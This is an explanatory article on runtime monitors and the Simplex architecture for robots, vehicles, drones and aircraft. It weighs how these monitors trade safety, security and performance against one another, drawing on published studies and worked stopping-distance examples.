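# Trade-offs when one runtime monitor must check safety, security and performance together

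## What a runtime monitor does and why its three aims conflict

A runtime monitor is a component that observes a system while it operates and judges whether it meets stated requirements. Self-driving cars, drones and warehouse robots need one because their main software is too complex for engineers to check fully beforehand, particularly when it contains neural networks. Many monitors can also overrule that software and switch to a simpler controller, an arrangement called runtime assurance. Engineers want the monitor to keep the machine from hurting anyone (safety), keep outsiders from interfering with it (security), and still let it get its work done (performance). These aims conflict. A monitor that stops the machine at the slightest doubt prevents more accidents, but it also leaves more work unfinished and lets anyone who can create a doubt stop the machine.

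### The parts, and one cycle of the Simplex architecture

For example, a robot might carry shelves around a warehouse where people also walk. Its *primary controller* plans routes and sets the speed. It does this well, but nobody has verified that it meets its safety requirements in every case. The *backup controller* does so little, perhaps only braking in a straight line, that engineers can verify it. The *monitor* determines which controller's commands reach the motors. The *fallback* is what the robot does after the monitor intervenes, such as stopping, slowing down or carrying on with fewer functions.

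The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which was first developed for upgrading industrial control software. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, described plants that kept outdated control software because a faulty upgrade could halt production. Redundant computers that vote on each output didn't solve this problem, because if engineers upgrade a minority of them, the old version still outvotes the new one, and if they upgrade a majority, a bug in the new version brings down the whole system. Simplex runs the new software beside a trusted component that can take over from it. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied it to a vapour deposition process in semiconductor manufacturing. After the Stuxnet worm showed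 that malware could reach industrial control systems, Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012), in *S3A*, proposed a version of Simplex for security.

The backup controller does not have to match the primary one. In an example from Sha and colleagues, an airliner's oxygen mask is not as good as a pressurised cabin, but it delivers the oxygen that passengers need. According to Crenshaw (2008), the combination is appealing because the system keeps the safety of one algorithm and gains the features of the other. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes the primary controller's capability from its authority over the machine, which lasts only while the safety conditions hold.

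Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, write the switching rule as a short algorithm that runs at every control step. Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that the robot can brake at 1 metre per second squared, that the algorithm runs every tenth of a second, and that a person is standing still ahead, with a keep-out zone around them. If *d* is the distance to the zone in metres and *v* is the speed in metres per second, the robot can still stop in time whenever

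2*d* ≥ *v*²

The backup controller can still keep the system safe from any state that meets this condition, and these states form the *recoverable set*. Now suppose the robot is 2.3 metres from the zone and moving towards it at 2 metres per second.

1. The sensors measure the distance and the speed.
2. The primary controller sends a command to hold the speed.
3. The monitor predicts the state one step later, which is 2.1 metres at 2 metres per second. Twice 2.1 is 4.2, and *v*² is 4, so that state is recoverable.
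4. The command goes through to the motors unchanged.

A tenth of a second later the primary controller sends the same command. The predicted distance is now 1.9 metres, and twice that is 3.8, which is less than 4. The monitor rejects the command and switches to the backup controller, which starts braking 2.1 metres from the zone and stops the robot 10 centimetres short of it.

The monitor stepped in before the robot entered the zone because the robot was about to reach a state from which braking could no longer keep it out. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which nobody would call safe even though it has not hit anything yet. How much margin to add to the minimum safety condition is a design choice with its own drawbacks.

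Once the person has walked away, an *unlatched* monitor returns control to the primary controller as soon as its condition clears, while a *latched* monitor waits for a separate release condition, such as an operator's approval. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still describes Simplex as two controllers and a decision module that switches between them in both directions.

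Some monitors only observe and report, unlike the enforcing monitor in the warehouse robot, which changes what the machine does. In *Heterogeneous Runtime Verification of Safety Critical Cyber Physical Systems*, Gautham, Rajagopala and colleagues (2020) built observe-only monitors for an emergency-braking system and put them on separate hardware so that they could not disturb the controller.

Enforcement can also work without switching controllers. A *safety filter* changes the primary controller's command just enough to satisfy the safety constraint, typically by computing the closest permitted command. For example, it might only reduce the robot's speed slightly in a situation where switching controllers would apply the brakes fully.

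### Safety, security, performance and the two kinds of error

*Safety* is freedom from unacceptable physical harm, whatever the cause. *Security* is resistance to deliberate interference, including attempts to make the system unavailable. *Performance* is how well and how quickly the system does its task. For a controller, that can mean response time or how closely the machine follows its set points, and for a warehouse it mostly means deliveries. *Availability* is the share of time the system can do its task. It is an aspect of performance, because a stopped robot makes no deliveries, and attackers also target it.

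Definitions of safety and security vary, which affects how a failure is classified. Hobbs and colleagues define security as freedom from harm from others, without mentioning availability, and they count mission failure among the losses that safety should prevent. Suppose a prankster has frozen the robot in an aisle. Their definitions make this failure hard to classify. Security seems intact because nobody has been harmed, but safety has suffered because the mission has failed. If safety covers only physical harm and security covers availability, this is clearly a security failure and the robot is still safe.

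A monitor can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is an intervention or alert when nothing is wrong, and a *missed alarm* is the absence of one when something is. Making a given monitor more sensitive usually reduces missed alarms but increases false ones, and the right balance depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of lift doors, which should almost never fail to detect a person in the way but can tolerate some false alarms because people can nearly always take the stairs.

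False alarms are less tolerable in fighter aircraft. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system takes over from the pilot and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. During its development, one pilot warned that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. Its designers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. This order proved critical to the system's acceptance.

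### The three conflicts

Safety conflicts with performance because a cautious monitor brakes for things that would never have caused an accident. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues measured this in a driving simulator in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026). They started from Perception Simplex, an existing design that stops the car when a verifiable detector based on lidar (laser distance sensing) finds an obstacle that the learned driving software has missed. They made the learned software miss a stationary obstacle and ran each case ten times.

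The unmonitored car crashed every time the obstacle was in its own lane, and the monitored car never did. But when the obstacle sat harmlessly in a neighbouring lane, the monitored car finished only one of ten routes, while the unmonitored car finished them all. The new design, Synergistic Simplex, finished seven. It lets the safety layer use the learned software's lane detection, so the car can just ease off the throttle for an obstacle in the next lane.

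Ten runs in an empty simulated street are a small sample, but the gap between one route and ten is hard to put down to chance. Bansal and colleagues conclude that high performance and strong safety guarantees need not compete. That is too strong, and their own mathematics shows why. Consider the case in which lane detection and obstacle detection have both failed. Let *f*₁ be the probability that the lane fault makes the driving decision fail, *f*₂ the same for the obstacle fault, and *f*₃ the probability that the lane fault corrupts the safety layer. The probability of failure is then

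- *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ without a monitor,
- *f*₁ with Perception Simplex,
- *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ with Synergistic Simplex.

With illustrative values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, these come to 55%, 10% and 19%. The new design recovers much of the lost performance but adds risk in a case that neither design's guarantee covers. The researchers acknowledge this trade-off and consider it a good one, and they may well be right.

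Security conflicts with performance because checks take time. Suppose the warehouse robot has to authenticate each sensor message before acting on it, which adds a tenth of a second. At 2 metres per second, the robot travels another 20 centimetres in that time, so it must either start braking earlier or drive more slowly. If its designers allow for neither, the security check reduces the safety margin.

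Isolation has a similar drawback. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) run a neural network and the safety-critical software in separate virtual machines, so that an attacker who breaks into the first cannot easily reach the second. Passing data between the two adds delay, and they warn that designers who ignore it risk poor performance or even instability.

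The conflict between safety and security is unusual because more of one can directly mean less of the other. If a robot stops for every person, anyone can stop it by stepping into the aisle or by making its sensors register a person who is not there. Gautham and colleagues note, citing earlier work on attacks, that false lidar signals can cause emergency braking or leave a vehicle frozen in place. A *forced fallback* is a fallback that an adversary deliberately provokes to deny service, and the monitor may be working exactly as designed when it occurs.

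One way to make the monitor harder to trigger is to require a second sensor to confirm the person before the robot stops, but then a single failed sensor is enough to make the robot miss a real person. Adding the monitor also gives attackers more places to try to get in. Hobbs and colleagues list this larger attack surface among the drawbacks of runtime assurance.

### Where the aims agree

Although the aims conflict, one check can sometimes serve both safety and security. If the robot has a radar as well as a camera, a disagreement between them can expose either a broken camera or one that someone is feeding false images. Gautham and colleagues use a simpler check that works in the same way. Their monitor flags any change in relative speed of more than 10 metres per second within one second, whether a faulty component or an attacker produced the reading.

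The isolation that Nesti and colleagues build also serves two purposes. It helps keep malware away from the brakes, and it lets the safety-critical side switch to the backup controller if the neural network's output arrives too late.

These benefits depend on the protection being independent of the system it protects, and drawing the two separately on a diagram does not make them so. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) points out that designers using Simplex still have to analyse the sensors, power, processors, memory and communication that the parts share. The two virtual machines of Nesti and colleagues, for example, run on a single chip. In the simulations of Bansal and colleagues, the learned software and the safety layer both rely on lidar, and the analysis assumes that no sensor fails. An accident or attack that disables a shared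 part can disable both the protection and the system it protects.

### Why an adversary is not just another fault

A random fault has a rate. The usual model, which the lecture slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity* present, gives the probability that a system runs for a time *t* without failure as

*R*(*t*) = e^(−*λt*)

where *λ* is the failure rate. With an illustrative rate of one failure per thousand hours, a robot has about a 99% chance of getting through a ten-hour shift. Safety engineering relies on numbers of this sort. In commercial aviation, according to Hobbs and colleagues, designers must show that the aircraft stays safe under any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours.

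If an attacker can deliberately cause an event, its rarity in ordinary operation offers little reassurance. Someone might, for example, arrange a combination of glare, speed and position that would otherwise occur once in a billion hours. An attacker can also exploit false alarms. A warehouse can tolerate a needless stop once a month, but a person who knows how to cause one can do so each time the robot restarts.

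Sha and colleagues suggested surrounding new software with extra runtime checks, accepting the loss of speed, and removing some of the checks as the risk falls. This is sensible for faults, because months of trouble-free operation are good evidence that few remain. It is harder to justify for security, because the same months are much weaker evidence about attackers, who may not have tried yet.

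## When the monitor takes over and what early intervention costs

The calculation in which the warehouse robot stops 10 centimetres short of the keep-out zone assumes perfect sensors and brakes that act instantly. Real brakes take time to act, and if the robot starts to slow down 0.3 seconds after the decision to brake, it travels another 60 centimetres at full speed and stops half a metre inside the zone. A monitor therefore has to intervene earlier than the idealised calculation requires, and how much earlier largely determines how much it reduces performance.

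### The recoverable set and the trigger boundary

Hobbs and colleagues start from the *constraint set*, which contains every state that violates no safety rule at that moment. In their example of two aircraft in formation, these are the states in which the aircraft are at least 30 metres apart. In some of these states a collision is already inevitable, for example when the wingman is 31 metres away but closing too fast. The *recoverable set* is what remains after removing those states. The trigger boundary has to lie inside the recoverable set because the monitor's information is always slightly late and slightly wrong.

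The recoverable set depends on the backup controller as well as on the machine. A robot whose backup can only brake in a straight line can recover from fewer states than one whose backup can also steer around a person, so its monitor has to step in sooner. According to Hobbs and colleagues, an automatic system for avoiding mid-air collisions considers nine manoeuvres, and a popular approach for systems with several manoeuvres is to wait until only one of them would still work. Adding manoeuvres can let the monitor step in later, but it also gives engineers more to verify.

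For the warehouse robot, the trigger boundary follows from the stopping distance. If *v* is the speed, *a* the braking deceleration and *t* the total delay in sensing, computing and applying the brakes, the robot needs a distance of

*v*²/(2*a*) + *v* × *t*

For example, at a speed of 2 metres per second, with a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared and a delay of 0.3 seconds, the stopping distance is 2.6 metres, of which 2 metres is braking and 0.6 metres is travelled during the delay. At 1 metre per second, the stopping distance is 0.8 metres. Halving the speed cuts the distance by more than two-thirds because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

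Now suppose the distance sensor can be wrong by up to half a metre in either direction. A reading of 2.6 metres might mean 2.1, so the monitor has to trigger at 3.1 metres at the higher speed and at 1.3 metres at the lower one. Most of the time this extra margin is wasted. When the reading is exact, the robot stops half a metre earlier than it needed to, and when the reading is half a metre too short, it stops a full metre early. (Half a metre covers honest errors only, since an attacker who falsifies the measurements need not stay within it.)

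The warehouse can pay for the margin in space, by keeping people and shelves half a metre further from the robot's path. Otherwise it pays in speed:

| Clear distance ahead | Top speed with an exact sensor | Top speed with a 0.5 m error |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 m | 2.00 m/s | 1.77 m/s |
| 1.3 m | 1.34 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.74 m/s | 0 |

The same half-metre margin reduces the robot's speed by 11% in the first row, by a quarter in the second and to zero in the third. It hardly matters in an open hall, but it can leave the robot unable to move in a narrow aisle.

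So far the person has been standing still. If they walk towards the robot at 1 metre per second during the 2.3 seconds it needs to react and stop, the gap has to be 2.3 metres larger, which makes it 4.9 metres before any allowance for sensor error. Some of the monitors that Hobbs and colleagues describe handle uncertainty by predicting a whole set of possible futures and intervening if any of them is unsafe. This is cautious, but it quickly leads to more unnecessary interventions when people can move in any direction.

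### Margins on a real rover and a real aircraft

Nesti and colleagues had to find their margins by experiment rather than calculate them, because their rover's wheels slipped on the floor of the laboratory corridor. The rover can travel at about 3 metres per second, and its lidar delivers a new measurement every tenth of a second, so the rover can cover about 30 centimetres between measurements.

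The rover has three zones around it rather than a single trigger boundary. When an obstacle enters the outermost zone, the safety software limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second, and in the next zone to 1 metre per second. In the innermost zone, the rover stops and waits for a person to acknowledge the stop. This makes early intervention less disruptive, because the first response to a doubtful situation is only to slow down. The researchers tested the front zones by driving the rover towards an obstacle at close to its top speed, and it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within one lidar cycle.

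The side zones were harder to get right. The corridor was only about two metres wide, and generous ones would have caused many false stops. Nesti and colleagues kept them small, arguing that the neural network never commands more than 1 metre per second, which is slow enough for small zones to work. But the safety margin then depends on the behaviour of a controller that the design treats as untrustworthy. In a simulated attack, they doubled the network's output to 2 metres per second. The rover weaved more but still finished the course, and the zones limited its speed in the bends without ever having to stop it. This is encouraging, but a single run in one corridor is weak evidence that the side zones are large enough at that speed.

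The rover's designers mainly had to find out how late the monitor could act. The designers of the F-16's ground collision system also measured how early it could act without being a nuisance. They used *time available*, which is zero at the point where a pull-up would just scrape the ground and increases with height. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and dive angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers derived a limit of 1.5 seconds from the results. If the system takes over with less time available than that, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the intervention is not a nuisance.

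The system has to act before the time remaining reaches zero, but it should not act while more than 1.5 seconds remain. Every allowance for delay, navigation error and inaccurate terrain maps has to fit within that window. Better maps improve both safety and performance because they make the allowance smaller. Hobbs and colleagues report that the system has a second mode, with smaller buffers and less protection, for pilots who fly low on purpose.

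A monitor that intervenes late can still prevent a crash. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### Calculating the boundary in advance or simulating it on board

The inequality 2*d* ≥ *v*² from the warehouse is an example of an *explicit* monitor. Engineers worked out the recoverable set beforehand, and the robot only has to insert two numbers. An *implicit* monitor has no such formula. At every step it simulates what would happen if the backup controller took over, and Hobbs and colleagues have it check two things:

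1. The simulated path stays within the constraint set all the way.
2. It ends in a state where the machine can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still for a ground robot or flying in a circle for an aeroplane.

For a robot braking in a straight line, both methods give the same answer. They come apart on machines with more complicated motion. Nesti and colleagues used an explicit monitor for a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor-driven arm has to keep balanced upright. Its state consists of two angles and two angular speeds. They approximated the recoverable set by an ellipsoid in these four dimensions and gave every state *x* an instability index,

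*x*ᵀ*Px*

where the matrix *P* describes the shape of the ellipsoid. The index is 0 when the rod is upright and everything is at rest, and 1 at the boundary. Calculating it took less than half a microsecond.

An ellipsoid is fast to check but only roughly fits the true set of recoverable states. To exclude unrecoverable states, the researchers had to make the ellipsoid much smaller than that set, so the monitor takes over in many situations that the backup controller could still have handled later. They then tested points on the boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5% and found none from which the backup failed. They acknowledge that this kind of sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

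The rough fit also let them save computing time by checking the current state instead of the predicted next state. Strictly speaking, the monitor should check the next state, as the warehouse robot's monitor does, because one bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable set before the next check. They report that this shortcut never caused a problem in their experiments, and they advise other designers to take it into account. The advice matters most to anyone who wants to improve performance by fitting the set more tightly, because that would remove the spare room that made the shortcut safe.

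Finding a large recoverable set in advance soon becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows, but simulating one manoeuvre usually remains feasible. Simulation is also easier to update when the environment changes. If someone moves the shelves, the warehouse robot needs only a new map, not a recalculated set. The F-16 system uses simulation and takes over when the predicted path of its recovery manoeuvre, with a buffer added, meets the terrain.

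Implicit monitors, though, need more onboard computing power, and their predictions get less accurate further into the future. They also check only a limited number of points along the path, so they could miss a violation between two points.

The second of the two checks is easy to leave out. *RTAEval* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023), a toolkit for comparing monitors, includes a simple switching rule for a car following another. The rule simulates the following car for a fixed time and hands over to the backup controller if the car would come within collision distance of its leader. This works as a demonstration, but it does not check whether the car is still recoverable when the simulation ends. By then, the car could be going too fast to avoid a collision a second later.

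Designers can also combine the two methods by calculating a small safe region in advance and simulating the way back to it. The larger the region, the shorter the simulation has to be. In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019) let the primary controller propose the way back. The machine may leave the region as long as the controller can supply a list of future commands that leads back there. The monitor simulates the list, stores it if it works, and lets the first command through. If the primary controller later fails to supply a working list, the system carries out the last one stored. The machine is therefore not confined to the region, even a small one, but the primary controller has to plan a return at every step and the monitor has to simulate it.

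### Giving control back

How long the backup controller stays in charge can matter as much for performance as when it takes over. In Abate and colleagues' design, it never hands control back. This makes safety easier to prove and is reasonable if the primary controller has broken down. But if the monitor switched to the backup because a person crossed the aisle, the robot would still be running on the backup long after the person had gone.

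Switching back immediately causes the opposite problem. The backup controller slows the robot until it is just inside the recoverable set, the primary controller speeds it up, and the monitor switches to the backup again. This can happen many times a second. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and warn that it can wear out actuators, disturb other components and make a ride unpleasant. Nesti and colleagues say it can also make the machine unstable. For this reason, the toolkit of Miller and colleagues counts the switches and measures the share of time under each controller, as well as how close the machine came to a collision. Safety filters avoid much of the problem by adjusting commands gradually.

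A common remedy is to make the condition for returning stricter than the condition for taking over. On the pendulum, the primary controller loses control when the instability index reaches 1 and regains it only when the index falls below 0.1. Since the index grows with the square of the distance from the balanced state, the return threshold is about a third of the way out to the boundary. In four dimensions, the region inside it has only 1% of the volume of the full ellipsoid. The researchers chose this threshold by trial. When they pushed the pendulum, the backup controller steadied it and the primary controller resumed control, as intended.

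Such a strict condition is practical for the pendulum because its backup controller also keeps the rod balanced, so the task continues during the fallback. The rover's backup controller only stops the rover, so each false alarm in the innermost zone keeps it stopped until someone comes to acknowledge the alarm.

Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Simplex*, treated taking over and giving back as separate problems. Taking over is urgent, but giving back can wait, because the car is under the backup controller in the meantime. For the urgent decision they trained a neural network on simulated drives to estimate how fast each controller would go and how likely it was to crash. The monitor then picks the controller with the higher value of

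*α*₁ × speed score − *α*₂ × collision likelihood

where the two weights set the balance between performance and safety. For the return, the monitor also subtracts a penalty that grows with the number of switches so far, and it considers a longer stretch of road instead of only the next step. It does this by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures with different weather, traffic and sensor failures and concentrates on the most promising choices. On a desktop computer, a search with 500 simulations took 0.94 seconds on average. This would be far too slow in an emergency, but it is acceptable for deciding when to end one. Additional rules prevented the car from switching back at intersections, on roundabouts or during lane changes.

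The researchers compared this with two simpler designs on four tracks in a driving simulator, with thirty runs per track. One never switched back, and the other used the quick one-step decision in both directions. The table shows median travel times, with the number of unfinished runs in brackets.

| Track | Never switches back | One-step return | Dynamic simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | 251 s (0) | 129 s (2) | 152 s (1) |
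| Suburb | none finished (30) | 108 s (0) | 111 s (0) |
| Freeway | 565 s (1) | 427 s (1) | 362 s (0) |
| Tunnel and city | 146 s (0) | 117 s (0) | 106 s (0) |

On the three tracks that both designs could finish, dynamic simplex, which can switch back from the backup controller, had a median time 27% to 39% lower than the design that never switches back. On the suburban track, the backup controller, which was the simulator's autopilot, failed in all thirty runs even when it drove alone, so giving it control permanently was unlikely to work. Simplex assumes that engineers have verified the backup controller, and this one was clearly too unreliable there to meet that assumption.

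The benefit of planning the return is less obvious from these times, because the one-step design was slightly faster on two of the tracks. But it switched back more often on all four, with 4.5 switches per run in the city centre compared with 2.4 for dynamic simplex. The benefit was clearer when Luo and colleagues permanently blocked the car's central camera during the drive. The one-step design then failed to finish 33 of 120 runs, compared with 6 for dynamic simplex. Returning control too early is much more dangerous when the software that receives it depends on a blocked camera.

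The rule for taking over is less convincing because it weighs speed against collision likelihood, so it could leave the primary controller in charge when that controller is much faster and only a little more dangerous. Designers can add a verified safety condition to the rule, as the researchers recommend for real applications, but the experiments used only the learned estimates. The handover also takes time after the decision, because only one controller runs at a time and the other must first run in the background until it has caught up with the state of the car. The delay in the stopping-distance formula should include that time.

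Longer planning did not always help either. With 2,000 simulations instead of 500, the average number of switches fell from 5.4 to 3.3, but the average travel time rose from 197 to 231 seconds.

### Giving the monitor better information

A monitor also intervenes unnecessarily when it knows too little about the situation. Perception Simplex, the older of the two designs that Bansal and colleagues compared, detects obstacles with a simple geometric method whose limits engineers can calculate. It is certain to find an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

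*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the algorithm. The further away an obstacle is, the taller it has to be. This limits how fast the car may drive, because it has to be able to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. But the method knows nothing about lanes, hence the needless stops for obstacles in the next one.

The learned driving software has the lane positions, but safety standards for road vehicles and aircraft software prohibit the safety layer from using such information because nobody can verify the software that produces it. If the safety layer used it, a fault in that software could spread to the safety layer, which is supposed to contain it.

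Synergistic Simplex makes an exception for functions that are independent of the one the monitor is guarding. Here the monitor guards obstacle detection and may use lane detection, because neither function depends on the other's output. It may not use an earlier processing stage on which obstacle detection depends, since a single fault there could make the learned software miss an obstacle and also mislead the monitor about it. Bansal and colleagues show that using such a stage raises the probability of failure from zero to the product of the probabilities that the fault gets through on each of the two routes, which is 10% for illustrative values of 0.5 and 0.2. They also exclude functions that come after obstacle detection, because using them would create a loop that their analysis does not cover.

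Under these conditions, the researchers prove that the car remains safe if only obstacle detection fails. The proof assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still, although it also holds for obstacles moving away from the car. They argue that lane faults can be left out because a car that cannot find its lane, like one that cannot brake, is unsafe with or without a monitor.

The comparison is imperfect because a brief error in the lane estimate, even if it might not make the car leave its lane, could make an obstacle directly ahead appear to be in the next lane. The car would then ease off the throttle, whereas Perception Simplex would have made an emergency stop. Independence means that neither function feeds the other, but both can still depend on a common source. In the experiments, a single learned model produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so one fault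 could have corrupted both.

Performance still improved a lot, from one completed route out of ten to seven. Those seven took about 15.1 seconds on average, compared with 10.5 for the unmonitored car, so even the gentler intervention made the trip 44% longer. Part of the extra time comes from the guarantee itself, because the unmonitored car drove faster than the speed at which the monitor is certain to stop it.

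Before overriding an unsafe plan, the safety layer in Synergistic Simplex can also send the obstacle's location to the learned software and request a new plan. If the new plan passes the safety check, the car follows it; otherwise, the car brakes. The driving software in the main experiments could not accept this information, so Bansal and colleagues tested this feature in another simulator with a different planner. The car finished 29 of 39 runs with a missed obstacle in its own lane.

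The paper contrasts this with its main experiments, in which no monitored car got past an obstacle in its own lane. But the simulator and driving software also differed, and the paper gives no result for Perception Simplex in the second simulator, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the exchange of information. The exchange worked when the planner began to change lanes before the car reached the braking zone. A larger safety margin moves that zone further from the obstacle, which leaves the planner less time to find a way around it.

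## Putting safety and security checks in one monitor

The monitors described so far base their decisions on distances, speeds and angles, and mostly assume those values are correct. An attacker can falsify the values or tamper with the software that uses them, so a monitor that also covers security needs other evidence. Designers can add security checks to the safety monitor or build a separate monitor for them. Either way, each check adds false alarms and takes processor time that the controller could have used.

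### What the two kinds of check read

A safety check reads the physical state, which for the warehouse robot means its speed and its distance to the nearest person. A security check looks for signs that someone has interfered with the computer or its data. It can measure how long a program takes to run, inspect messages between components, or compare a sensor reading with the value that a model of the machine predicts.

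The monitoring program in *Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones* (2026) runs on board a custom-built drone and logs sensor readings, motor speeds and every command message it receives. When the researchers falsified the GPS position in flight, both the sensor readings and the motor responses showed anomalies. Recording both is useful because a false position can look plausible by itself.

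*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) pairs a model of the vehicle's normal behaviour with a check on its software. The software check compares hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters a file. It shows clearly whether the files have changed, but nothing else. The behaviour model can catch new kinds of attack if engineers can describe normal driving accurately, which is difficult.

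In *A Multilevel Cybersecurity and Safety Monitor for Embedded Cyber-Physical Systems*, Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2019) monitored a small aircraft's flight controller at a lower hardware level. One of their monitors checks the settings of the data lines, another checks whether the data have stopped or keep repeating, and a third checks that the program jumps only to permitted addresses. When they changed the transmission speed of an emulated GPS receiver during operation, the first monitor cut the receiver off.

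A safety check cannot replace security checks, because it relies on measurements that an attacker can falsify. In the simulations of *Secure Safety Filter* (2025), a drone flew with an ordinary safety filter while an attacker falsified a measurement in four ways. All four attacks made the drone fly worse, and two made it violate the safety constraint. In another, the false offset was small enough for the safety margin to absorb. A filter designed for falsified measurements brought the drone back to safety in both cases where the ordinary filter had failed.

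### S3A: timing as evidence of an intruder

The Secure System Simplex Architecture (S3A) of Mohan and colleagues adds a timing check to the usual physical check. Control software tends to repeat the same short calculation, so its running time hardly varies, and malware running inside it will usually make it take longer.

In their prototype, the primary controller runs on an ordinary computer and balances a rod on a moving cart, using 50 control cycles a second. The monitor and the backup controller run on a separate chip. The sensors and the motor connect to that chip, so even an intruder who has taken over the whole computer can reach the motor only through the monitor.

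The researchers first executed the control code up to a million times and timed each execution. In the test they examined most closely, which had 100,000 executions, nearly all the times settled into a band about 0.6 microseconds wide.

1. The control code sends the chip a message when it starts and another when it finishes.
2. The chip measures the time between them and accepts anything from 4.6 to 5.7 microseconds. This is a little wider than the band because the messages themselves take a varying time to arrive.
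3. Between control cycles, the computer's idle program also sends messages. Otherwise an intruder could leave the control code alone and work in the gaps.
4. If a message arrives too early, too late or out of order, the chip hands the motor to the backup controller.
5. The chip also checks the rod's angle and the cart's position, as an ordinary Simplex monitor does, and can switch for that reason alone.

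The timing check detected an intrusion within 5.7 microseconds, and each message cost the processor only 0.05 microseconds. For comparison, the researchers took over the controller and immediately drove the motor so as to topple the rod as fast as possible. A monitor that only watched the rod and the cart needed five control cycles, or 100 milliseconds, to notice. (A table in the paper gives 10 milliseconds, but five cycles at 50 a second take 100.)

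These figures are impressive, but the "malware" was a loop of extra arithmetic, which timing checks are good at detecting. An intruder who only replaced one stored number with another might not change the running time at all. The physical check would still apply, but it covers only the dangers that engineers anticipated. Mohan and colleagues point out that Stuxnet wrecked motors by running them too fast and then too slowly, and a monitor that did not check motor speed would have allowed it.

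The researchers also give no rate of false alarms, and their measurements suggest that it could matter. A few of the 100,000 runs took much longer than the rest because other devices were using the same connection to the chip. At 50 cycles a second, 100,000 runs take about 33 minutes, so if the same share of runs were slow in service, the monitor would hand over control a few times every half-hour with no intruder present. The researchers had already switched off interrupts, which would have disturbed the timing further, and they expect purpose-built real-time hardware to avoid the slow runs. As with the Furuta pendulum, a false alarm does little harm here because the backup controller keeps the rod upright.

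### Deriving both kinds of monitor from one model

In S3A, engineers designed the physical check and the timing check separately. In *Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification* (2022), Cardoso, Ferrando and Fisher derived safety and security monitors from a single diagram.

An attack-fault tree has an unwanted outcome at the top and branches down to the faults and attacks that could cause it. Gates connect the levels. An OR gate requires one of the events below it, an AND gate requires all of them, and a sequential AND gate requires all of them in a given order. Designers usually draw these trees early in a project. Cardoso and colleagues reuse them at runtime by attaching to each event something a monitor can observe, such as a message with certain content. Each path through the tree then becomes a pattern of observations, and software generates a monitor to detect it.

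They tried this on a simulated rover that inspects a nuclear facility, with radiation damage as the unwanted outcome. After they removed the unneeded branches, four paths remained, two for faults and two for attacks. All four begin with the rover travelling to or arriving at an inspection point and measuring high radiation there. On the fault paths, the rover then fails to leave within ten seconds. On the attack paths, someone changes its destination after the control software has sent it to the route planner.

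In one recorded run, the rover measured high radiation at 16.1 seconds and received its next command to move 14.1 seconds later, at 30.2 seconds, so the monitor reported a fault. The monitor also gave the right verdict on the paper's other example runs, including four with no faults. The researchers found almost no overhead, and it stayed nearly constant as they gave the rover more places to inspect.

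The example is small, and its monitor detects problems but does not respond to them. Still, the example shows how much safety and security checks can share. The fault and attack paths differ only in their last steps, so Cardoso and colleagues could combine all four paths into one monitor. They could also have generated separate monitors for faults and attacks from the same tree, which they recommend when the two need different recovery mechanisms.

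The branch labels don't reliably distinguish attacks from faults. The monitor would report an attack if a software bug changed the destination, and a fault if an attacker only delayed the command to leave. Cardoso and colleagues acknowledge, citing earlier work on drones, that nobody can identify an attack from runtime events alone, because faulty hardware or software could have produced the same events.

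### Fault or attack?

This attribution problem matters because faults and attacks need different responses. If the warehouse robot's distance sensor is faulty, restarting it or switching to a spare may be enough. If someone is feeding it false signals, the restarted sensor will receive the same signals, and the spare may too. Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* that responding to the wrong cause can make the damage worse.

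In the flight-controller monitors of Gautham and colleagues, for example, the GPS data line inside one monitor locked up. The next monitor stopped receiving data, treated this as an attack on the GPS receiver and disconnected it, although the receiver was neither faulty nor under attack. The consequences were limited because the other sensors kept working.

Xue and colleagues try to tell the causes apart with two detectors. The first sits beside the controller and compares incoming measurements with those that a model of the machine predicts. The second sits at the machine and compares incoming commands with those that the controller should be sending.

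If a motor weakens, the machine moves differently from the prediction and the first detector raises an alarm. The second detector does not, because the controller still reacts correctly to the sensor measurements. A skilled attacker on the network between the controller and the machine can falsify both the commands and the measurements so that the controller receives measurements that match the prediction. The first detector then misses the attack, but the second raises an alarm because the commands reaching the machine no longer fit its real measurements.

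| Detector at the controller | Detector at the machine | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Quiet | Nothing wrong |
| Alarm | Quiet | Fault |
| Quiet | Alarm | Stealthy attack |
| Alarm | Alarm | Fault and stealthy attack |

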